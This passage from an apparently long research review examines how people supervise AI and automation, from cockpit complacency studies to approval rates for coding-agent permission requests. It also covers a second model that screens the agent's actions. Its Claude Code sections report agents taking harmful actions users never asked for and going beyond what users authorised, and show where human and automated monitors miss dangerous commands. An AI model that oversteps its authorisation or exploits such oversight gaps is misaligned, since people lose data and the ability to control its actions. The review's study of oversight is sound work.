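The third objection is that current AI systems make fewer mistakes than the older ones used in most of these studies. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that language models often diagnose as well as physicians and sometimes better. As models improve, doctors who overrule the AI will more often be wrong. The AI's remaining mistakes may also be harder to catch, if they occur in cases that doctors find difficult too.

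The effect sizes in these experiments therefore can't be applied to a modern clinic. The finding that professional experience gives some protection against wrong advice is more robust, because it appears with both real and simulated AI and in several kinds of diagnosis. But the protection is usually partial, and years of practice poorly predict whether a particular doctor will benefit from AI. These studies provide no good evidence that doctors get better at spotting a tool's mistakes as they spend more time with it.

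Less experienced doctors also often gain more when the AI is right. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, AI support raised the share of correct treatment decisions among non-specialists from 60% to about 85%. Expert specialists, who had less room to improve, showed no significant gain. Giving such a tool only to a hospital's most senior doctors would probably avoid much of the harm from wrong advice, but would also lose most of the benefit.

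## Supervising automation that is usually right: from pilots to programmers

Doctors may become less watchful when an AI is nearly always right, and so could anyone who supervises reliable automation. Psychologists have studied this problem since the early 1990s, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. They describe two effects. Automation complacency means failing to monitor the automation, usually because it has been working well. Automation bias means relying on the automation's cues instead of looking for information oneself, which can lead people to accept wrong ones.

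These effects can lead a pilot to make an omission error, such as overlooking an engine fault because no warning light came on, or a commission error, such as shutting down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning without checking the other instruments. Complacency leads most directly to omission errors, but it can also cause commission errors if the pilot has stopped checking the advice.

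### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Checking takes attention away from other work, and when automation is reliable, nearly every check finds nothing wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how a decline in checking can reinforce itself. Each correct output raises the operator's trust, so she checks less. This usually does no harm, so she checks even less. The more reliable the automation is, the longer this can continue before a failure interrupts it.

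Checking less can also be sensible. If it takes ten seconds to read a command properly, and one command in 1,000 would destroy an hour's work, a programmer spends nearly three hours reading for every hour she saves. But if that one command would delete a customer database that takes 100 hours to rebuild, she should read them all. Errors are equally rare in both cases, so we can't tell whether someone checks too little without knowing how much damage one would do.

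Approval requests also make very poor alarms. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the programmer sees 999 needless requests for every useful one. She can easily learn to ignore them, as with the false alarms that Parasuraman and Riley describe.

### Experiments with pilots and students

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

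After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. Some of the constant automation was consistently poor, so people may have missed failures as much because it was predictable as because it was accurate. When people had no task except monitoring, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having other work to do, as pilots and programmers usually have.

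In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not overcome it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Eighty students followed a moving target with a joystick while also reporting their position on a map and responding to gauges that entered a red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

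| Average per student | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | n/a |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses, all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

On average, the students thought the aid was about 82% reliable, when it was actually 94% reliable. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, even though accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted them, so overestimating the aid does not explain why they followed it. Judging by a questionnaire about trust, their problem would have seemed to be too little trust in the aid.

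The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it got right, and about six fewer on the other 12. At those rates, an aid that was wrong on about one event in five would have given no net benefit. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, and in an aircraft one missed engine fire would outweigh any number of late position reports.

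Professional pilots also make these errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots who flew highly computerised aircraft complete flight scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no effect on their errors. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. These pilots may have been more conscientious to begin with, so a new rule from an employer might not have the same effect.

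More experienced pilots in that study were more prone to omission errors, whereas experience gave radiologists some protection against wrong advice. One possible reason is that most of the radiology experiments tested wrong suggestions, which a reader can compare with the image. To avoid an omission error, a person has to notice something that nobody has pointed out. Another possible reason is that experienced pilots have also spent years watching automation that seldom fails. Their domain expertise and tool experience grew together, so we can't tell from the study which one made them less watchful.

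### Training people with failures

If complacency comes from seeing automation succeed, showing people its failures might prevent it. This is the main remedy researchers have tested. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 23 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check its work by calling up the readings themselves. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail in training, when it missed two of ten faults.

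In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had already seen the aid miss faults. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22% and 18% overlooked it. The warning alone had done little, but the first group seems to have learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from the training.

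The aid misdiagnosed the final fault. About 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, and seeing the aid miss faults in training made no difference. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students saw the aid give wrong diagnoses in training instead of missing faults. They later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent.

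This can be good calibration, because an aid that misses faults may still be excellent at diagnosing the ones it finds. Lee and See would call it high specificity, since the students' trust attached to particular functions. But it means trainers have to demonstrate every kind of failure they want people to catch, which is difficult with a general-purpose AI that can fail in ways its developers haven't thought of.

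Manzey and colleagues tested how long the effect of a failure lasts. They gave 88 engineering students a similar aid that made a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Half of the students had also seen it make one at the start. In between, the aid made either five or 20 correct diagnoses.

| Followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---:|---:|
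| Had not seen the aid fail | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Had seen the aid fail once | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing one failure reduced the share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis from about 20% to 4.5%. A longer run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference, although the theory of self-reinforcing trust predicts it would increase errors. Students who had seen an early failure slowly regained their trust in the aid as it kept working, but still checked about 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% among the others.

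If this holds outside the laboratory, how long someone has used a tool matters less than whether they have seen it fail. The two can be almost unrelated when failures are rare. If one in 10,000 commands is dangerous, a programmer who approves 50 a day will encounter a dangerous one about every 200 working days. If she approves it and nothing visibly breaks, she may count it as another success.

People can also check the right information without paying attention to it. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had looked at, which Manzey and colleagues call a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. In another of their experiments, students who caught the aid's mistake spent longer on each reading that contradicted it, while those who missed it spent no longer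 than usual. A log showing that an operator opened the right screen is therefore weak evidence that she reviewed it, and the same is true of a radiologist's cursor movements.

Failure training has serious limitations as a remedy. The percentages in the first experiment come from groups of around ten people. All the participants were students who used the aid for a few hours, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that in real work these effects develop over months and years. The training also made failures look common. Someone who has seen an aid miss two faults out of ten has good reason to watch it closely, but if it misses one in 1,000 at work, watching it that closely could waste time. A trainer would have to show people what failures look like without misleading them about how often they happen.

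### Approving a coding agent's actions

A programmer who approves a coding agent's actions by hand is in a similar position to these students. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and warned of "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, the acceptance rate was 97%.

The approval rate alone is not enough to tell careful review from habit, but Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which the right answer was known. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

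Testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands. Anthropic reports the totals and the two kinds of disagreement, and the other figures in this table are calculated from these.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
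|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human review would have added almost nothing to the automated check, because the testers missed most of the same dangerous commands. They caught six of the 116 that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Having them review everything auto mode allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

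Testers did worse when the dangerous command came late in a session. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Users of the real product reject about 3% of all permission requests. If the testers rejected harmless commands at a similar rate, then late in a session they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so we can't tell whether they got worse at spotting danger or became less willing to reject anything.

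The 17% and 5% figures also come from different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Only testers who got through 50 prompts could be in the later group, and those who read every prompt slowly were less likely to get that far. Some of the decline could therefore come from a larger share of fast clickers in the later group. A study could avoid this problem by assigning each tester in advance to see the dangerous command after a fixed number of prompts, and making sure everyone got that far. Still, Parasuraman and colleagues found a loss of vigilance after about 20 minutes, so at least some of the decline is probably real.

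The test may make human review look worse than it is. Testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a dangerous command. A programmer who has spent three months on a project knows which folder holds the only copy of the data, and has a strong reason to read a command that deletes it. On the other hand, people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated. Every tester also met a dangerous command within a single session, while someone who goes months without seeing one has more time to lose the habit of checking.

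The figures also cover only changes within a single session, so they don't measure the effect of experience with the tool. A person's attention may recover by the next morning. Claude Code's heaviest users approve fewer actions by hand, but that doesn't show whether they read the remaining prompts more or less carefully than beginners do. Researchers could find out by running the same test with new and long-time users and comparing how many dangerous commands each group rejects at the start of a session.

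### Handing the checks to another model

Anthropic published these results to justify changing the product. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In October, the company announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic chose which tests to run and report, and it had a commercial interest in the outcome because auto mode lets the agent work longer without stopping. But only a very large bias could produce the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

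The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The AI took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the systems flagged more harmless sessions among those in auto mode, auto mode's percentage would be lower even if serious harm were just as common.

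How good the change is depends on how carefully the user reviewed actions before. In its March post, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. It conceded that for someone who carefully reviews every action, the switch was "arguably a regression". The August test suggests that few people review that carefully, at least on somebody else's project. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production systems.

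An automated check could also make better use of people's attention. In the March tests, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then among 100,000 actions the check would block about 400 harmless ones and 83 of the 100 dangerous ones. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would see about five false alarms for every real danger, compared with 999 if they reviewed every action. The agent often finds a safer way to proceed after a block, so the user would have even fewer blocked actions to review.

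However, the other 17 dangerous actions would go ahead, and the user would be less likely to be watching. She now supervises a reliable check while doing something else, and Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency under those conditions. She also gets less practice at judging commands. Auto mode is probably still an improvement for most users, because they caught so little before, but it would be unwise to count on them to catch the dangerous actions it misses.

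### Small approvals and larger decisions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent asks them to approve, 13 times the rate at which they reject individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely.

Users probably supervise an agent's plans better than its commands. A plan describes what the agent will build, which the user usually has an opinion about, while a command concerns how the agent will do it, which the user may have been glad to delegate. Plans also come up less often, and reading one can be the user's main task for a minute or two. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants monitored well when they had nothing else to do. Baumann and colleagues' data also fit this account, since many of the interruptions in their sample came just as the agent finished planning.

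But a rejection rate doesn't measure how many mistakes people catch. Plans probably need changes far more often than commands, because a request like "add a payments page" leaves many details unspecified. If 40% of plans didn't match what the user wanted and 1% of commands were unsafe, a perfectly attentive user would reject plans 40 times as often as commands. Rejecting a plan may also just mean asking for one more step, so some of the 39% may be normal collaboration.

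People can also approve an important decision without understanding it, like the designer in Ma and colleagues' study who let the agent make the whole plan. Asking a user to approve a few substantive decisions therefore protects her only if she knows enough about the subject to judge them. When users review commands, they often lack attention more than knowledge, since the testers missed commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous.

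The August test and the older experiments used very different tasks, and together they are fairly strong evidence that people are poor at catching rare dangers through a long series of small approvals. People may plausibly engage more with plans, but these data don't establish that they catch serious mistakes more often in them. A direct test would give one group a plan that includes deleting a table of customer records, give another group a command that does the same thing, and compare how many people in each group object. It should also vary the number of plans. A programmer who runs ten agents at once may have dozens of plans to approve in a day, and could end up approving the fiftieth as automatically as the testers approved commands.

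## Why the cases point in different directions

The cases disagree partly because researchers measured different things, such as teachers' time, programmers' settings and doctors' diagnoses. The table compares the cases. "User" in the fourth column means the AI's output goes only to the person using it. "Partly" in the sixth column means people joined or left the group. In the last column, "Partly" means researchers had only indirect signs of correctness, such as passing tests.

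| Case | Expertise | Work handed over | Who gets the output | Change with expertise | Same people followed? | AI's correctness known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers on SchoolAI | Tool | Planning, grading, chats with students | Teacher, students, parents | More time on teacher tools | Partly | No |
| Claude chat users | Tool | Writing, analysis, questions | Mostly unknown | Fewer orders, more back-and-forth | No | No |
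| Copilot chat users | Tool | Look-ups, writing | Mostly unknown | Very little | Yes | No |
| Claude Code users, by sessions | Tool | Coding actions | User | More auto-approval and interruptions | Partly | No |
| Claude Code users, by subject knowledge | Domain | Coding work | User | More work per instruction | No | Partly |
| Clinicians with drafted replies | Tool | Messages | Patients, after review | Possibly more drafts used | Partly | Partly |
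| Seminar organisers | Tool | Emails | Speakers, mostly after review | More comfort with drafting and sending | Yes | No |
| National security professionals | Domain | Estimates, forecasts | User | Less weight on advice | No | Yes |
| Students with a quiz assistant | Tool | Quiz answers | User | Less reliance after visible errors | Yes | Yes |
| Radiologists given wrong suggestions | Domain | Diagnoses | User | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted | No | Yes |
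| Radiologists with a clot detector | Tool | Spotting blood clots | User | Fewer AI findings rejected | Partly | No |
| Airline pilots | Both | Monitoring aircraft systems | User | More missed faults | No | Yes |
| Students supervising an automated aid | Tool | Finding faults | User | More checking after seeing a failure | Yes | Yes |

Researchers followed the same people and knew when the AI was right in only two of these cases, both short experiments with students. None of the cases shows how months of real work with an AI change a person's ability to catch its mistakes.

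Separating the two kinds of expertise removes some of the conflict. As people gain experience with a tool, they mostly let it do more, as the programmers, seminar organisers and hospital radiologists did. People who know their subject well accept fewer of the AI's conclusions but can give it more work. An accountant might reject Claude's proposed accounting treatment of a lease but still have it reconcile 4,000 transactions. The teachers and chat users are harder to place because they changed how they used the AI and may have delegated more or less work overall.

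### When checking is worth the time

A simple model shows why expertise can lead people to check more in one setting and less in another. Checking pays when

error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of checking

Suppose 5% of an AI's outputs contain a mistake, and each uncaught mistake wastes 300 minutes. A novice takes five minutes to check an output and catches 20% of the mistakes. His check saves 0.05 × 0.2 × 300 = 3 minutes on average, less than the check takes, so he would do better to skip it. An expert takes three minutes and catches 80%, so her check saves 12 minutes on average.

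| AI's errors | Novice's 5-minute check saves | Expert's 3-minute check saves |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5% of outputs, 300 minutes each | 3 min | 12 min |
| 0.5% of outputs, 300 minutes each | 0.3 min | 1.2 min |
| 5% of outputs, 30 minutes each | 0.3 min | 1.2 min |

Checking is no longer worth the expert's time if the AI improves enough or if mistakes become easy to undo. When a mistake wastes 300 minutes, the expert should check if the error rate is above 1.25%, and the novice only if it is above 8.3%. At an error rate of 0.5%, neither should check, so their logs would look the same even though the expert could catch four times as many mistakes.

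The model also applies to what people should delegate. At a 5% error rate, the novice loses an average of 15 minutes per output if he doesn't check it. The expert loses six, three for the check and three for the mistakes she misses. If the AI saves each of them ten minutes of work, only she should use it. But he is slower at the task, so it might save him more than 15 minutes, in which case he should use it too.

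So far, the model has left out any harm that checking does. But some of the ear doctors overruled an AI that was right. If the expert wrongly "corrects" 1% of good outputs and loses 300 minutes each time, she loses about three extra minutes per output on average. That loss is tolerable when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, but when the AI is wrong only 0.5% of the time, it is more than twice the time her checks save.

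The model also leaves out accountability to the recipient. Suppose a mistake in a worksheet wastes five minutes for a teacher and for each of her 30 students. At a 5% error rate, a three-minute check that catches 80% of mistakes saves an average of 0.2 minutes of the teacher's time, which is less than the check takes. If she also counts the students' time, it saves 6.2 minutes. A doctor may feel obliged to read a message to a patient even if reading it takes more time than it saves.

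The other omission is overconfidence, which matters because people act on what they believe about the AI and themselves. An expert who thinks the AI is wrong 1% of the time, when the true figure is 5%, expects her check to save only 2.4 minutes, so she skips it. A novice who thinks he catches 80% of mistakes, when he catches 20%, expects to lose eight minutes per output to checking and missed mistakes, but he actually loses 17. He would therefore delegate a task that saves him ten minutes before those losses, and end up worse off even though he checks every time.

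People who stop checking an AI's work no longer learn how often it is wrong. A few random checks can therefore be worthwhile even when the average check isn't, especially after the AI or the task changes.

### Learning and cheaper checking

If people learn where an AI fails, their reliance should rise for the tasks it does well and fall for the others. The seminar organisers came close to this pattern, since their growing comfort with automatic sending was clearest for routine invitations. Claude Code users' move to full auto-approval is weaker evidence of learning because the setting covers every action in a session, safe or dangerous.

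To learn how reliable an AI is, people also need to see its mistakes. The students with a quiz assistant learned whether it was reliable only when they saw the correct answers. Programmers often see a failed test within minutes, while a teacher may never hear that a lesson plan contained a wrong date. If learning were the main cause, behaviour should change more among programmers than among people using a general chat assistant. The results fit this prediction, since programmers' auto-approval doubled with experience while the behaviour of people using Copilot, a general chat assistant, barely changed. But many other differences between the products could explain this.

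Experts may get more work out of each instruction because they recognise bad results quickly and can therefore hand over long tasks. Anthropic found the gap between novices and experts within every kind of coding work and every band of task value, so it isn't simply that experts choose bigger jobs. However, experts may also just write better instructions, which would produce the same gap even if they checked results no faster than novices.

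Anthropic's study of agents that companies run through the API gives more direct evidence that the effort of checking matters, though it doesn't compare beginners with experts. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks probably go wrong more often, so people who considered only the error rate would check them more. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes less practical as tasks involve more steps. It also suggests that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, but it can't measure experience in the API data.

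### Responsibility and confidence

Responsibility to recipients could explain why teachers spent less time on student chatbots, and it fits the "human in the loop" account that Agnew gave GovTech. But it explains where people start better than how they change. Most of the interviewed doctors wanted to approve each message, and there is no sign that they had ever felt otherwise. The organisers became more willing to let the agent write to speakers directly, the opposite of what one would expect if their sense of responsibility were growing.

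Confidence in one's own skill explains the advice experiments better. The national security professionals and the self-rated financial experts both resisted advice, and neither group had to worry about a recipient. Whether such resistance is a mistake depends on the person's actual skill. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely on AI too little. It also describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people who were more confident in their own abilities put more effort into evaluating the AI's output, while those who trusted the AI more put in less.

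Confidence can therefore make people check AI advice more and reject it more often. Checking helps if they can recognise a mistake, but rejecting advice helps only if their own answer is better. This may be why confidence seems useful in the survey and harmful in the experiment, although the survey relied on people's own reports of how critically they think.

Confidence alone can't explain why the programmers give agents longer tasks, since people who trusted only themselves would not do so. The programmers would have to be confident that they could direct the agent or repair its work, and the studies of coding agents don't measure that confidence separately.

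### New tasks, settings and models

Changes in the work itself could produce several of the shifts. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%, according to Anthropic. The estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. Someone who joined in October might supervise the agent differently in later sessions because she was analysing sales figures rather than fixing a bug.

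The mix of tasks on Claude's chat service also changed quickly. From November to February, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes part of this shift to school holidays and part to an influx of casual users, both of which can change the mix without users learning anything about AI.

In the February study, experienced Claude Code users auto-approved more than newer ones. Both groups started with manual approval, so product defaults alone don't explain the difference. But anyone who wanted full autonomy from the start would have looked like a cautious beginner until she changed the setting.

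Settings also make it harder to distinguish manual sessions from automatic ones. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and 43% had rules allowing general-purpose tools such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing any command. A session can therefore count as manual even though the user approves very little. Now that many new users start in auto mode, a future comparison could find that beginners give the agent more freedom than long-time users who kept their old settings.

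Better models can explain changes over time, but not differences between people using the same models in the same week. Anthropic compared Claude chat users within a single week, and long-time users still gave fewer orders than newer users. The explanation is more plausible for Claude Code, where people's later sessions came months after their first, and for the hospital radiologists, whose software may have improved over five years.

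### Selection and survivorship

Selection may explain the results wherever researchers compared different people, and it can bias those results in either direction. Teachers need to plan every day, so heavy users of SchoolAI will tend to favour teacher tools. A programmer who auto-approves can leave one session running while starting another, so heavy users of Claude Code will tend to favour autonomy. Selection could therefore make experience seem to have opposite effects on teachers and programmers, even if it has no effect on either.

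Suppose 100 programmers try a coding agent, and 20 of them auto-approve everything from the first day. Ten of those 20 reach 750 sessions within five months, because they can run several sessions at once. Of the 80 who approve by hand, only 16 do. Auto-approvers then make up 20% of new users and 38% of experienced ones, close to the rise in Anthropic's data, though nobody has changed a setting. Some real users probably did change their settings, but Anthropic's published curve can't show how many.

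A rapidly growing user base can also change the averages. The longest Claude Code turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, and Anthropic suggests that one reason was new users, since the user base doubled between January and mid-February. If new users can shorten the longest turns, uncommitted users could lengthen them by leaving, and neither shift would be evidence of how individuals change.

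Experience can change behaviour, at least in the short term. Selection can't explain the results of experiments that randomly assigned people to see an AI fail, or the organisers' ratings, which came from the same ten people on two consecutive days. For chat assistants, selection is the best explanation for most of the gap, because individual Copilot users changed only slightly. For teachers and programmers, selection could account for anything from a small part of the shift to nearly all of it.

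### AI literacy and self-assessment

Knowing how AI works might help people decide when to rely on it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found in most of their seven studies that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. Most people expect the opposite. Before those studies, the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, and all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

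One study gave 234 undergraduates a 25-question test on AI and asked how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments. The possible answers were not using it (1), using it for ideas (2), rewriting its draft (3), fact-checking its text (4) and submitting its text as written (5). This scale also runs from self-assistance to direct-to-recipient use, with the lecturer as the recipient. Each additional correct answer on the test was associated with a score 0.05 points lower on the scale, or half a point for ten answers.

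That is some evidence that students with more AI literacy hand over less work, but not that they check the chatbot's output more carefully. Students who knew more were also less likely to use the chatbot at all, which lowers their average just as more careful checking would. The students also reported what they would do rather than what they had done, and they may not admit that they would submit a chatbot's essay unread.

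Tully and colleagues think people who know less about AI are more interested in using it because they are more likely to find it magical and feel awe. In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew more rated AI as more capable and feared it less, but were slightly less interested in using it. So their lower interest doesn't seem to come from knowing how often AI makes mistakes. But in another study, with 1,006 people, those who knew more were keener to use AI for tasks that don't seem to require distinctively human qualities. This could be good calibration, but only if AI is better at such tasks, which the researchers didn't test.

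A reply published in June 2026 narrows the finding further. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth*, reanalysed Tully and colleagues' study of 401 people's past use of AI. The original study had averaged five kinds of tool, including writing assistants such as ChatGPT, image generators and health apps. Inouzhe Valdes confirmed that people who knew less used AI more overall, but the link was much stronger for the less familiar tools:

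| Predicted chance of never having used the tool in the past six months | Low AI literacy | High AI literacy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Writing assistants | 27% | 35% |
| Four other kinds of tool | 50% | 82% |

"Low" and "high" here mean two standard deviations below and above the average. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, the difference for writing assistants was not statistically significant. With the original study's controls, people who knew less used writing assistants significantly more often, but they were not significantly more likely to have used them at all. He also chose how to split the tools after seeing the original results. Still, writing assistants are the closest of these tools to what teachers and chat users work with, and the evidence that people who know more avoid them is weak.

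In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested whether people know how well they have done with an AI's help, which is closer to calibration. They had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from an American law-school admission test, using ChatGPT-4o at least once per problem. Participants got 13.0 right on average but thought they had got 16.5 right. People who worked without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.5.

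Much of this overconfidence may have been overconfidence in ChatGPT. Participants thought it would have solved about 18 of the problems by itself, but it averaged 13.7. Someone who expected ChatGPT to do that well and mostly copied its answers would naturally give herself a high score. Many participants probably did copy them, since Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question.

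Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more. The correlation was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Two other parts of the literacy questionnaire, critical appraisal and practical use, had no significant link to overestimation. In Aalto's announcement, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, overstates these results by saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

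The questionnaire also asked people to rate their own knowledge, whereas Tully and colleagues tested it. People who rate themselves generously will report both a good understanding of AI and a high score, even if neither affects the other. Self-ratings also call for caution because in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' self-rated AI skills did not predict how they managed their use of a language model in a science task or how well they did. A workshop changed what they did with the model more clearly than it changed their self-ratings.

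In a less noticed result that matters more for calibrated reliance, Fernandes and colleagues found that participants' confidence was a poor guide to which answers needed another look. It averaged 82 out of 100 when their answers were right and 77 when they were wrong. Participants who rated their own AI literacy highly were more confident in general, but no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

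Koch argues that AI can improve people's work much faster than it improves their understanding, and that they then judge themselves by the work. The designer in Ma and colleagues' study showed such a gap when he produced a complete notebook he couldn't explain. Koch expects people with domain expertise or outside feedback to be less prone to this error. That seems plausible, but it is a prediction, and he notes that most of the direct evidence comes from a few kinds of task.

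### A study that could separate learning from selection

A decisive study would have to control when people start using an AI. Suppose a group of school districts plans to give 2,000 teachers an AI assistant for lesson plans, feedback and messages to parents. Researchers randomly assign half the teachers to start in September and half in February. Both groups get the same model and default settings. In February, the researchers can compare teachers who have five months of experience with otherwise similar teachers who have none.

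They would also need to follow the September group from the first day. Suppose these teachers send 30% of the AI's output to students and parents without reading it in September and 18% in February, while the new group sends 24% unread in February. Half of the 12-point fall then comes from changes that affected everyone, such as better models or the time of year, and half from experience with the tool. If the teachers who later became heavy users sent only 20% unread in September, that ten-point difference from the average reflects who they were before they had any experience with the tool.

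To find out whether people review well, the researchers would plant mistakes, such as another student's mark in an email to a parent. The system would record whether the teacher caught the mistake and correct it before anyone else saw it. Teachers would agree to this in advance without knowing which outputs contained mistakes. The researchers could plant them in 1% of outputs for half of each group and in 5% for the other half. The cost model predicts that those who encounter more mistakes will start to check more, provided they learn about the ones they missed.

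At 20 outputs a week, a teacher in the 1% condition would see fewer than one planted mistake in February, too few to judge her individually. But 500 such teachers would see about 400 in total, enough to distinguish a group that catches 40% from one that catches 50%, if few teachers drop out. A higher rate of planted mistakes would give more precise results but make the assistant seem less reliable than it is. The researchers should also test domain expertise at the start with a task without AI, to see whether veterans catch more mistakes from the first week or only after some practice.

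The system would have to record who received each output and whether the teacher had opened or changed it first. For student chatbots, it should count the students' conversations rather than the teacher's minutes of use. These records would show whether experienced teachers move towards self-assistance or just start reviewing the AI's output before students receive it.

Teachers who give up on the assistant must stay in the analysis, because excluding them would bring back survivorship bias. They would no longer generate outputs to check, so the researchers could ask everyone to review the same set of AI-written emails and lesson plans in February. Teachers waiting to start might also pick up habits from colleagues who already use the assistant. Giving every teacher at a school the same start date would reduce this problem, but teachers at the same school tend to resemble each other, so the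 study would need more than 2,000 teachers to be as precise.
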